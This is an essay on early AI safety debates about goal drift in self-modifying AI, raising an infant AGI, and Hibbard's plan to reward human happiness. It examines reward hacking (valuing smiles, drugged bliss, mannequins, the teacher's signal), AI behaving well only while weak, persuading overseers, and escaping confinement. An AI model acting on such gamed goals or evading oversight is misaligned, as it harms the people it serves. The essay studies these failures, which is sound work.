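The percentages are crude and may overstate or understate the danger. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so 100 independent steps of 1 percent typically leave a goal only about 10 percent from where it started. But even a 1 percent loss could be serious if the part lost is the requirement to ask permission.

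Goertzel's objection gives little support to the idea of fixing an AI's goals later. If errors compound, early ones are more serious, because every later rewrite builds on them. He called Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that had outgrown human control "a very reasonable one". His argument is mainly an objection to the Institute's solution, since an AI that began with a sound goal might still lose it.

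### Drift and deliberate improvement

Goertzel had compared goal systems to the weather and other complex systems whose stability is hard to predict. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May 2002 that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, which he saw as an intelligent being capable of making choices. He said that if someone examined the finished AI and saw a goal system following a complicated dynamic, rather than a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself, its designers had "screwed up the job completely". He thought that people who saw self-improvement as random drift could not build a Friendly AI, because they would overlook the forces that made self-improvement more than drift.

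He was right that purpose makes a difference, because a mind that inspects its own changes can reject many of the bad ones, which a weather system can't do. But the error in Goertzel's example damages the judgement the mind uses to inspect those changes, so it could check every change and still end up with the wrong goals.

Yudkowsky also warned designers against relying on metaphors. He thought comparing the work to creating one's own philosophy was more useful than comparing it to commanding a human or building a tool. Still, anyone who relied on even that comparison would expect behaviour that a machine doesn't produce automatically, presumably including the habit of looking for one's own moral mistakes. His reply describes what a successful Friendly AI would be like, but it doesn't explain how the AI's judgement would recover from damage.

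Some damage looks repairable. An AI could keep a copy of its earlier self, give both versions the same thousand moral cases and investigate wherever they disagreed. That should catch many accidental errors while both versions understand the cases, but the new version would later face decisions that the old one couldn't follow. Some disagreements would be improvements, like the traffic controller's change of side, and the AI would have to use its current judgement to tell which.

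In 2000 Yudkowsky had himself described a related weakness. The best way to play chess, or to do most other tasks, is much the same for a Friendly AI as for a hostile one. An AI would therefore learn a lot about its subgoals while its top-level goal, Friendliness, stayed "crystalline and brittle". If Goertzel was right, this weakness was more serious, because the concepts that give Friendliness its meaning would keep changing as the AI learned, while the AI got little practice in applying Friendliness itself.

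### Abstract and concrete values

In his May 2002 essay, Goertzel gave another reason to expect trouble, drawn from a theory of mind he had developed in books during the 1990s. He proposed that concepts form a "dual network", a hierarchy combined with a web of sideways links, with more abstract concepts higher in the hierarchy. In this theory, if an abstract concept A covers B and C, the part of the mind that deals with A will probably also have a high degree of control over the parts that deal with B and C.

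He thought values followed the same pattern. Nearly all people value human life, but different cultures derive very different rules about capital punishment and abortion from that value. In an AGI, valuing human life might itself be a rule derived from valuing life in general.

Goertzel expected an AI to overturn a goal system with Friendliness at the top because he believed the dual network was an attractor, a form that complex systems tend towards. He also thought Friendliness was an unnatural value for a radically nonhuman mind. He called the dual network a hypothesis and admitted his own arrangement, with values such as the creation of new patterns at the top, came with no guarantee.

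Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied on 6 May that this "conflates event structure and category structure". A hierarchy of categories shows what is a kind of what, as a poodle is a kind of dog, while a hierarchy of goals shows what leads to what. A father who wants his sick daughter to recover might study organic chemistry to find her a treatment. Chemistry is much more abstract than his daughter, but studying it is still the subgoal.

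Yudkowsky thought goals tend to centre on what psychologists call basic-level categories, the most abstract ones that still bring a specific image to mind ("chair", but not "furniture"). He considered much of the content of Friendliness easy for people to think about at that level, and thought an AI might come to see it the same way, partly with its programmers' help. Even if the content stayed highly abstract, he thought it would not be very hard to keep it stable. The AI would need continuing feedback, if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button, and known relations between the abstract ideas and concrete things.

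Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about how goals are structured. Nothing in the logic of goals requires abstract ones to rank highest, and Goertzel had only a hypothesis that self-modification would rank them that way. Goertzel may still have been right that some abstract values last longer. An AI can recognise a new pattern by a mathematical test, whereas its idea of happiness depends on many other concepts that may change. But a lasting value doesn't necessarily benefit people, since an AI that always valued new patterns might find more of them by dismantling a city than by leaving it alone.

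Yudkowsky's own safeguard also has a limit. The yes/no button helps only while the programmer knows which answer is right.

### Keeping the AI in human company

In March, Goertzel had suggested a remedy that also depends on people. Human minds tend to keep the same definitions of concepts as the minds they often deal with, and he considered this a key part of culture. He thought it quite possible that an evolving Novamente's idea of Friendliness would stay acceptable to people only if the system were constantly involved with Friendly humans. He added that this was no "demonstrable panacea".

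This works among people partly because they have similar abilities and need one another. If a man starts using "fair" to mean "good for me", his neighbours soon object, and he wants their cooperation. An AI far more capable than the people around it might not need them, and it might change too quickly for them to notice. The primitive program for which Yudkowsky designed his automatic pause made about 1,000 improvements a day. At that pace, an AI that talked with people once a day would rewrite itself about 1,000 times between conversations. If each rewrite lost 1 percent of its goal and the AI repaired nothing, almost none of the goal would be left by the next day.

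The AI might also continue to understand what people mean by Friendliness without acting on it, just as an anthropologist can use a tribe's word for "sacred" correctly without holding anything sacred. If the AI is much more persuasive than the people around it, it may also shift their idea of Friendliness towards its own, and they will all agree that nothing has gone wrong.

In his May essay Goertzel asked why an AGI as far above people as people are above sheep or ants should particularly value them. His remedy was to keep the AI in human company so that it would stay Friendly, but an AI that gained nothing from that company would have little reason to stay in it unless it was still Friendly. The remedy looks much better early on, while the AI still learns from people and they can follow what it is doing well enough to catch some of the early errors that matter most. Once the AI is far more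 capable than people, something else has to keep its goals in place.

### Loosemore's many constraints

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist on the SL4 list, wanted a different structure. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he divided an AI into an intelligence and an underlying motivational system, whose modules determine what gives the AI pleasure. He thought an AI that could understand these modules and switch them on and off would probably not keep its original motives. For example, he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, and afterwards wished he could remove whatever module made him angry. He thought this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" rather than a further motive.

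Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, had argued the opposite in the same exchange. He said an AI that wants only to make paperclips won't override that goal just because it understands it, since overriding it "isn't what it wants". Loosemore's example of a father who regrets shouting at his son supports Atkins, because the father's regret most likely comes from his love for his son.

Loosemore then imagined an AI that was motivated only by curiosity and could choose what it would enjoy in future. It would see that some choices, such as a passion for paperclips or having no morals, risked wiping out every sentient being, and that compassion did not. He thought the AI would be slightly inclined towards compassion, though he admitted that no law of nature required it. But he had also said that the AI would have no criteria for choosing either way, so even this slight inclination is unexplained.

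By October 2005 Loosemore was proposing experiments in which the motivational system would be kept separate from the AI's stack of immediate goals. Researchers would put different versions into small systems, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and watch whether they stayed stable and cooperative and how they responded to threats. Michael Wilson, who took the Institute's side on the list, wrote in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005) that the idea was reasonable on its face but "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" given the dangers. He thought that trying to design a stable Friendly motivational system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed, and that a humanlike mind was a bad starting point. When Loosemore replied that there was no workable theory of Friendly AI either, Wilson agreed that he didn't have one but said the Institute was making steady progress on the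 groundwork.

Loosemore's clearest explanation of why such a mind should be stable came several years later, in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011). The mind would consist of many simple agents, each adjusting to its neighbours until the whole system settled into a state that satisfied most of a huge number of weak constraints, none of them decisive. If the AI began with empathy for humans, a bizarre new motive would break a great many constraints at once, and the system would return to its earlier state. Loosemore compared the chance of a cosmic ray turning the AI violent to the chance of one giving a person a working third arm. He also expected the AI to keep its own redesigns consistent with its original empathy, whereas in 2005 he had thought that an AI's first motives probably would not determine its final ones.

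Having many constraints does protect against independent faults. Suppose 101 constraints decide by majority whether a plan is acceptable, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that most are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. If a single cause makes them all fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one constraint. The change in concepts that Goertzel described could be such a cause, because every constraint on how to treat people depends on what the AI counts as a person. A system that always returns to its original motives will also preserve any mistake in them, as Yudkowsky warned in 2004 when he wrote about holding a target fixed.

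### Goertzel's later work on goal drift

Goertzel returned to the problem, under the name "goal drift", in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (August 2008). In goal drift, an AGI starts with a certain top-level goal, gradually modifies its code, and ends up with different goals because of unintended side effects. Goertzel used hypersets, mathematical sets that can contain themselves, to represent goals that refer to themselves, such as "help people and keep this goal". He then treated each self-modification as a function that turns one goal into another, and looked at the effect of applying such functions repeatedly.

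A simple formula, much cruder than his mathematics, shows when drift from the original goal stays limited. Suppose each rewrite multiplies the AI's existing distance from that goal by c and then adds a new error e. The distance settles at e/(1 − c) if c is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. In the last row of the table, the losses level off because c is about 0.1.

Goertzel's analysis suggested to him that important goals people would want an AI to have might plausibly survive repeated self-modification, though he stressed that he had proved nothing. This was more hopeful than his view in 2002, but he did not settle how severe goal drift would be in practice.

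A commenter on his blog objected to giving the AI an extra goal of preserving its goals, because defending them would take resources the AI could use to help people. An AI that foresaw situations in which abandoning its aims would look deceptively good could simply be wary of them. The commenter agreed that the best way to achieve a goal is nearly always to keep it, but asked why the AI should keep it in the exceptions. For example, a blackmailer might threaten to harm thousands of people unless the AI permanently gave up its aim of helping them. An AI that judged the change by its present goal, as the Institute's argument requires, might have to accept the blackmailer's demand.

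Goertzel took up the problem again in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). He preferred not to call it "provably Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a closely related problem, because part of the difficulty has nothing to do with Friendliness: an AI that becomes incomprehensible to its creators might lose any goal, Friendly or not. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (late 2024), he was still working towards a formally sound and practical approach, and he now considered moderated changes in goals as well as stable goals.

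## Raising an infant AGI and teaching it ethics

Preserving an AI's goals through thousands of rewrites is worthwhile only if the goals are good to begin with. Goertzel planned to instill many of these goals through upbringing. A project would start with a young machine that had a few simple drives, let it form its own concepts from experience, and teach it to care about people once it had some idea what people were. Goertzel explained in his May 2002 essay how this developmental approach might work in Novamente.

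### The PleasureNode and two kinds of value

Novamente contained an object called the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the chemical and electrical signals that carry pleasure in a human brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the PleasureNode's satisfaction. The actions that bring the most pleasure in the next minute are often not the ones that bring the most over a year, so to do well in the long run the system would have to invent many complicated subgoals, some with no visible connection to pleasure. Goertzel distinguished this pleasure from the system's happiness, which he saw as a complex pattern of activity across the whole mind.

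Programmers could connect some values, which Goertzel called "Easy", to the PleasureNode from the start. These values were to create new patterns, know a diverse set of patterns, preserve old patterns that had proved useful, and stay healthy. A program can measure all of these without any information about human life.

He thought that in theory an AGI might not need its own health as a basic value, because a machine that wanted to do good could work out that it had to stay in working order. His early prototypes needed this value anyway, because they had to treat running out of memory as bad without first reasoning that a crash would harm other living beings. He thought programmers might be able to remove the value once the machine had matured.

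The "Hard" values included preserving life and making other beings happy. A baby AGI would have no concept of life or happiness, and Goertzel thought both ideas were too subtle for programmers to program in. He also thought projects such as Cyc, which tried to supply a machine with ready-made concepts, were unlikely to succeed. Evolution has given people a lot of brain circuitry for recognising faces, which makes it easier to see whether somebody else is happy. Novamente had nothing like this in 2002, and Goertzel had put off work on its senses for at least a couple of years. He warned that without such senses a system might become superhumanly intelligent but never learn to tell whether a person was happy, and might turn to mathematics or astronomical data instead.

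### A lesson in happiness

Goertzel considered two ways to give an AGI the Hard values. Programmers could wait until a mature Novamente had formed its own concept of human happiness and then link that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread most concepts over many nodes and links, so the right ones would be hard to find, and connecting them to the PleasureNode might alter the concept. He also thought the machine would be fairly likely to undo the change when it later modified itself. He preferred to give teachers a control that raised the pleasure signal directly. If the AGI repeatedly felt pleasure around happy people, he expected it to learn that happy people were valuable.

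Suppose a teacher shows an infant AGI two children laughing over a board game and raises the reward signal. The AGI must work out what it was rewarded for. The children were happy, but they were also smiling and making noise, and the teacher was in the room. One lesson can't separate these explanations, so the teacher needs other lessons that can.

| What the AGI might conclude is good | A lesson that would correct it |
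|---|---|
| Smiling | A guest smiles politely through a miserable dinner, and the teacher gives no reward. |
| Laughter | A girl sits silently absorbed in a puzzle, and the teacher gives a reward. |
| This teacher's company | A second teacher gives the same lessons. |
| Whatever makes a teacher raise the signal | None. |

No lesson can correct the last conclusion, because it accurately predicts every reward, including any the teacher gives by mistake. Whether the AGI settles on that conclusion depends on the learning method and goals its designers gave it. Yudkowsky had made the same point about an AI that cared only about praise.

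The teacher can correct the other mistakes, but only by noticing the cases that matter. If smiling and happiness go together in 95 of every 100 scenes, only about five lessons in a hundred can teach the difference. A teacher who judges happiness mainly by smiles will get those five wrong, and a thousand more lessons of the same kind will only make the AGI more confident that smiling is what counts.

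Goertzel also saw a problem with timing. Nobody could give an AGI the Hard values before it had formed concepts of life and happiness. By then, he admitted, it would probably have grown "an extremely complex self-organizing mind" that people might find very hard to adjust. This is most difficult for programmers who want to link a concept to the PleasureNode, because they have to find the concept first. A teacher can still raise the pleasure signal in a mind that nobody understands, but can't look inside to see what the AGI has learned to value. The teacher has to judge by its behaviour, which may look right for the wrong reasons while the AGI is weak.

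A reader of the essay on an AGI mailing list concluded instead that builders shouldn't launch an AGI until they had found a way to wire in any value that was vital. He suggested wiring in help with recognising a few early examples of an idea such as happiness, then letting experience broaden the idea. He also thought a wired-in value might have lasting effects on the young machine even if it later discarded the value. His approach is probably closer to how human infants learn than either of Goertzel's methods, since babies don't have to discover from scratch that faces are worth looking at.

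### The stages of ethical development

Goertzel later worked with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente, on how to teach an AGI ethics. In their 2007 paper *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, they expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, as children do, so teachers would have to behave well themselves. An AGI that heard fine principles and saw people break them might learn hypocrisy. They also thought nobody should expect an AGI to follow a principle until it had met many examples of it in action. They thought teaching an AGI would be much like bringing up a child, except that a failure could do far more harm.

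The next year they presented a theory of four ethical stages at a workshop held after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The theory drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of children's mental growth, Lawrence Kohlberg's work on how people reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan's on empathy and relationships. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) set out the stages again. To see how the stages differ, suppose the pupil has knocked over a tower that a child built from blocks.

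1. A pre-ethical pupil may notice that the child is upset, or may not. It has some empathy, but the empathy comes and goes, and the pupil shows no consistent regard for what others feel or intend.
2. At the conventional stage it knows the golden rule. It would object if somebody wrecked its own tower, so it sees why the child objects. It has a sense of fairness and of law and order, and it feels most for those who resemble it.
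3. A mature pupil tries to make its principles fit together. It can reason that somebody very unlike itself might also mind about a tower. It can also decide when to act against its feelings, for instance if the tower is blocking a fire exit.
4. An enlightened pupil doubts that moral certainty is possible. It has compassion for all sentient beings, is willing to revise its deepest beliefs, and watches itself for lapses. Goertzel thought few humans came close to this.

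Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to fit their lessons to the pupil's stage. An AGI that hadn't yet learned to share would gain little from a lecture on justice. They also wanted teachers to give reasons along with rewards. This could reduce the ambiguity in the lesson about happiness, because "I rewarded you because she was enjoying the puzzle" rules out many wrong guesses, but only if the AGI already understands "enjoying" roughly as people do.

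The theory assumes that a pupil's ethics and intelligence grow roughly together. They do in most children, partly because both take years to develop, but they might not in a fast takeoff. Suppose a pupil needs a year to get through each stage and its ability doubles every month. By the end of a stage, it would be 4,096 times as able as at the beginning, and the teacher would have prepared the lessons for a much less able pupil.

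The last stage also conflicts with keeping an AI's goals fixed. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes GOLEM, a design Goertzel proposed in 2014 that could be wrapped around another AGI. GOLEM would search for better versions of its own program and run whichever one it predicted would best achieve its goal. The parts that judge success never change in a fixed GOLEM, which should make it easier to prove safe, while experience can change every part of an adaptive one. An enlightened pupil needs the adaptive version, since the fixed one would permanently limit it to what its teachers had managed to teach. The risk is that the pupil could then revise its deepest beliefs for the worse.

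Yudkowsky didn't want an AI's values frozen either. His reason, which he gave Hibbard in May 2003, was that people of the future would almost certainly look back on his own generation as barbarians. He and Goertzel wanted much the same kind of adult AGI, but they disagreed about what an infant AGI had to contain to grow into one.

### Babies and pets in virtual worlds

An AI that learns by imitation needs people to imitate, and in 2007 Goertzel planned to find them online. According to The Escapist, a video game magazine, Novamente intended to put its software into virtual pets in worlds such as Second Life, where people meet and talk through animated figures. The pets would become more intelligent as they interacted with their owners, and talking parrots and babies would come later. Goertzel told the blog UgoTrade that the great attraction was the huge number of people available to teach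 them. He also had a business reason, since he expected smart pets to sell.

Goertzel was optimistic about taking an AGI through Piaget's stages of development. In a talk from around the same time, he described this approach as hard but well understood, whereas copying a human brain depended on a lot of unknown technology.

A crowd of teachers would show the AGI many kinds of happiness, which should help it avoid mistaking smiles for happiness. But a crowd will also include people who would teach it bad behavior for fun, and Bugaj and Goertzel had themselves insisted that it mattered who trained an AGI. Goertzel and Pitt later suggested giving more weight to teachers whom other players seemed to accept, perhaps judging by how often others came back to them. They admitted that this was hard to measure. It would also favor popular teachers, whether or not they were good.

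Other builders had similar plans. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that many speakers at a conference organised by the Singularity Institute itself concluded that the best way to create an AI was to rear it like a child. Sam Adams had led IBM's Joshua Blue project, which aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old. His team studied developmental psychology and neuroscience before designing a system that learned about itself and its virtual surroundings. Adams thought a learner had to balance "superstition" (seeing false patterns) with forgetting. An AGI that had decided smiling was good would have a superstition in his sense, and could forget it only if later experience showed that the pattern was false.

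Bailey was less comfortable with the idea. He asked what would stop an AI baby with superhuman intelligence and "the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy" from escaping its virtual world onto the internet.

Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS, was among those who later defended starting with a baby-level AI. Bieger and colleagues (2015), with Wang as a co-author, pointed out that critics of confinement usually imagine a superintelligent AI that charms its keepers or hides its intelligence, and that a baby-level AI can't do either. They thought explosive growth would require more hardware, software, knowledge or skill, so keepers should control what the AI could acquire. It might become dangerous once it could both read and use the internet.

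This argument works well for an infant AGI but much less well for an adult one. It also fits badly with the plan to teach AGIs in online worlds. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to connect a young AGI closely to the internet and to large numbers of people, and they noted that this was almost the opposite of confining it. It is hard to see how a project could keep an AGI well guarded for long while thousands of people were teaching it.

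### What a child brings to its upbringing

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with children left out most of what makes raising a child work. He illustrated this with a science fiction story he had heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They remove the lever that controls this power and take it home, and their own ship can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

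Kind and occasionally strict parents, he argued, are a lever of this sort. They trigger responses that millions of years of natural selection have built into human babies. A baby AI has none of these responses unless somebody builds them in. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, and they credit everything to upbringing because it differs from family to family. He noted that upbringing doesn't fully determine how even humans turn out, since many abused children become decent adults, although they are much more likely than others to abuse their own children.

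Yudkowsky added that responding to circumstances usually takes extra machinery. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to sense the cold, which an animal that always has thick fur doesn't need. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind if people treat it kindly needs something to connect the treatment to the result. He applied the same argument to resentment. Bugaj and Goertzel had warned that an AGI whose makers denied it freedom might rebel like a malicious teenager, and Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write the code for a sullen teenager line by line.

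A reader objected that general intelligence can be an exception. A machine that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13, so a general learner may respond to many circumstances that nobody planned for. The objection weakens Yudkowsky's point about rebellion, because an AGI that learns by imitation could pick up resentful behaviour from resentful people, and one with almost any goal might resist people who got in its way. The objection is less effective against his point about kindness, because a general learner can find out what hurts people without any special machinery for caring about it.

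The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment in which people raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the programmers' design of the child AI would determine how it depended on that environment.

Goertzel could reply that he had never imagined a blank slate. In 2002 he had written that a copy of a human brain would start with human values, but that nobody should expect an AGI built on different principles to arrive at a modern Western moral code by itself. So he wanted to wire in the Easy values, and he thought Novamente would need good senses. Some years later, a critic accused people who wanted to bring up a baby AGI of treating machines as if they were human. Goertzel answered that most of them weren't making this mistake. He expected OpenCog, Novamente's open-source successor, to become loving and ethical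 if people taught it to be, and he said this intuition came from knowing how OpenCog worked.

The critic asked Goertzel to show which parts of OpenCog would distinguish friendly behaviour from three other kinds the critic had described, and make the system choose the friendly kind. Goertzel sketched an answer. OpenCog stored its goals explicitly, along with its estimates of how likely each action was to serve them in a given situation. Researchers could inspect these estimates while a young system did simple things, to check that it was acting for the right reasons, and then watch for any trend in the wrong direction as it matured. He admitted that the estimates would be hard to interpret in a complex system, and said his team was too busy building OpenCog to work out the full argument.

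This is a better plan than judging a pupil only by its behaviour, and it might well catch an AGI that had learned to value smiling. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection that an AI needs the particular machinery that turns kind treatment into kindness, not just some built-in structure. Goertzel and Pitt described two pieces of OpenCog that might provide part of that machinery. One would bring another being's emotional state to the system's attention, much as some researchers think mirror neurons do in people. The other was an initial bias towards seeking the teacher's approval. But swindlers also pay close attention to other people's feelings, and a pupil that wants approval may learn only to look good.

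Goertzel and Pitt accepted much of the Institute's premise. They traced human empathy to the body, including an infant's physical contact with its parents and people's ability to breathe in time with one another. A robot or a game character lacks these sources of empathy, so they thought copying human motivation into one would be risky. They preferred to give an AGI explicit top-level goals and let it derive subgoals from them. This approach is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 design than to ordinary child-rearing, although they wanted several top-level goals and left room for spontaneous activity.

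The Institute also disagreed about what the infant should be allowed to do. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a young Friendly AI shouldn't meddle in the real world. If it had to act, it should do what its programmer said, perhaps with a right to veto instructions it judged inhumane. He trusted the programmer more because an infant AI probably wouldn't understand human values or the world any better. A virtual world may not fully satisfy both sides. A pupil there can smash a virtual vase and learn from the reaction without breaking anything real, but if it can talk to the people behind the other characters, it can already affect the real world.

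Yudkowsky was in a weaker position on the details of teaching. He had conceded to Hibbard that his theory was unfinished without them. He had shown that somebody must design the machinery that teaching relies on, but his own side hadn't designed it either.

### What became of the teaching programme

As planned, the work began with virtual animals. *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, 2008) presented a method for teaching animals in Second Life without language, though such animals are far from understanding the golden rule.

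By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt were using OpenCog to control game characters, but having human players act as teachers was still only a plan. The characters' drives came from a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner and included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they wanted to see how different drives affected one another and hadn't chosen these ones to promote friendliness. They thought AGI was progressing slowly enough that it was in no danger of getting ahead of work on ethics.

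Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's 2014 book on building AGI has a chapter on the subject, *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*. In a 2015 article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Goertzel wrote that it was not yet fully clear which top-level goals an advanced OpenCog should have. He proposed a provisional list, which included joy, and expected that experiments with early systems would largely settle the question. He had said much the same about Novamente in 2002.

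In 2021 he wrote that his work had not yet fully achieved either of its aims, understanding general intelligence and guiding the building of benevolent AGI. His team was developing a new version of OpenCog called Hyperon. There was no AGI to take through the four stages, so the central claim of the developmental approach remained untested. His work on stable goals was still theoretical in late 2024.

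By 2021 Goertzel also doubted that one isolated project would raise the first AGI. He thought it would more likely emerge from a combination of many AI systems, including commercial ones. That worried him because the best-funded teams mostly worked on what he called "selling, killing, spying and gambling". A machine built to pursue such purposes without question would be hard to teach ethics.

Goertzel (2023), in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, observed that language models such as GPT-4 could predict fairly well whether ordinary people would consider an action good, and could describe how people with different outlooks would disagree about it. He concluded that ethical reasoning was not one of the harder problems in AGI. In 2002 he had thought a machine would almost certainly have to learn what happiness was through its own experience, with good vision and hearing and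 a patient teacher, but GPT-4 had picked up a usable version of the concept largely from text.

That removes one obstacle to the Hard values, since a machine can now have the concepts long before it is an AGI. Goertzel didn't think it fully solved the problem of AGI ethics. A system that can predict what people will call cruel still needs a reason to avoid cruelty, which the PleasureNode was meant to provide in Novamente.

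## Hibbard's proposal to reward human happiness

Goertzel's PleasureNode gave a young AGI pleasure as a goal, but its teachers had to connect that pleasure to human happiness later. Hibbard proposed making human happiness the machine's basic reward from the start, with its other values growing out of it. He and the Institute argued about this plan on and off from 2003 to 2012. More than any other part of the dispute, their argument concerned the third premise, that good behaviour in a weak machine doesn't show that its goals are right.

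### The 2001 design

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, described the plan. Hibbard expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and much more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined controlling robots with laws, such as one against injuring people. Hibbard thought laws were always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

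Hibbard preferred to control the machine's values. He argued that learning needs values that mark some results as good and others as bad, as food and pain do for animals. He thought a machine's basic value should be love for all humans, by which he meant wanting them to be happy and prosper. The plan had three steps.

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
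2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines as an innate emotion, so that people's happiness rewards these machines and people's unhappiness punishes them.
3. The complex machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and use the predictions as rewards too.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If nine people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and a tenth scores 2, the tenth person's death raises the average from 7.4 to 8. Hibbard wanted the machine to behave more like a mother, who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. Even a wish for human company could be a problem if people wanted to be left alone, so he suggested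 rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it.

The plan has a weak point between its first two steps. Simple machines recognise human happiness, and a far more powerful machine then uses their output as its goal, so any mistake in the recognisers becomes part of that goal.

### A baby's love for its mother

In May 2003 Hibbard explained to the SL4 list why he thought such a simple reward would be enough. He expected an AI to have a model of the world, which it would use to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which of its earlier actions earned a reward. For example, a smile at breakfast might result from a present the machine had ordered a week before. Hibbard thought that as the model improved, the machine would connect its simple values to many others.

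Hibbard gave the example of a baby, which starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As its mind develops, these become a rich set of values about its mother. He expected the same in "any truly intelligent AI". A machine that began by valuing simple signs of happiness would build a model of what makes people happy over a lifetime. Because the reward came from people, its values would also change as theirs did.

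Hibbard thought the Institute was wrong to focus on shaping how an AI reflected on its goals. He thought designers needed only to make the AI's learning and reasoning accurate, give it the right values, and choose well-adjusted teachers. He wanted these teachers screened as carefully as people who control major weapons, and monitored by the public.

He also complained that the Institute had never defined its own initial values. *Creating Friendly AI* called for the AI to work out what was good by separating what all humans share from what varies between them. Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to do that, which left the AI's early values to whoever programmed it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a young AI should have limited senses and powers, but noted that it would need access to a great many people to discover what they had in common.

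This complaint was fair. *Creating Friendly AI* explained how an AI should treat its goals, but not what a programmer should reward at the start. Hibbard at least proposed an answer, which was to reward human happiness.

His comparison with babies is less convincing, because he treats two changes as one. A baby may learn that its mother is where milk comes from, or it may come to love her. A baby that had learned only where milk comes from would be just as content with a machine that delivered warm bottles. Reinforcement learning readily produces the first kind of change, since it teaches the learner what leads to reward without changing the reward itself. Hibbard didn't say what would produce the second kind in a machine.

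### Drugs and mannequins

Durant Schoon, another member of the list, asked Hibbard on 14 May why the simple values would grow at all, and why they would grow in the right way and for the right reasons. If an AI followed the letter of its law without understanding why the law existed, he wrote, people might end up full of tiny robots that kept them in a drugged bliss. He regarded happiness as a signal that somebody had achieved a goal, and thought it was a mistake to make the signal the goal.

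Schoon wanted an AI that knew why its values were good. If an accident or an attacker corrupted a value, such an AI could work it out again from what it knew about people. He also thought this was the only safe design for a seed AI, which would choose the values of its own successors. He admitted that this was "a tall order" and that Yudkowsky was still working on it.

Yudkowsky addressed the objection on 29 May, after Hibbard posted his draft regulation. The draft defined happiness by facial expressions, voices and body language, and called for experts in human behaviour to train the recogniser. Yudkowsky replied that a euphoric drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this definition. He added that the AI would appear to work as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

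Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a machine that reacts to whatever is in front of it, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind would predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with a loving family, enough food, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. As an example, he said that one of his own simple values was the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

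The reply works for drugs like heroin, which makes people miserable in the long run, so a machine that looked far enough ahead would avoid it. But foresight helps only when the reward eventually falls. Suppose a good life earns the machine an average of 6 points a day and a perfected drug, with no hangover and no loss of health, earns it 10. The further ahead the machine looks, the better the drug appears. The machine would reject the drug only if its reward counted drugged happiness for less, and a person's face and voice might not show whether their happiness came from the drug.

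Hibbard's marriage is a poor example for his case. He would have hated the doll because he cared about his wife, and her voice pleased him because he could hear from it how she was. If he had valued only the sound, the tape recording would have satisfied him.

He also pointed out that Yudkowsky could use the same argument against any definition of value that referred to something a machine could observe. He thought this was why the Institute had left its supergoal undefined, which gave dishonest designers a loophole. He had identified a real dilemma. An observable sign of happiness is clear enough for a law or a program, but a powerful machine might produce the sign without the happiness. An idea such as Friendliness avoids that problem, but nobody can check whether a given machine is Friendly. The Institute proposed to solve this by having the AI treat observations as evidence about its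 goal, but in 2003 it hadn't shown how to build such an AI.

### The tank story and the smiley faces

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of technical failure, in which code does what its programmers wrote but not what they expected.

To explain what he meant, Yudkowsky told a well-known story. The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it then classifies the other half perfectly. But it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on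 the other half of their photographs hadn't exposed the mistake, because those had the same pattern of weather.

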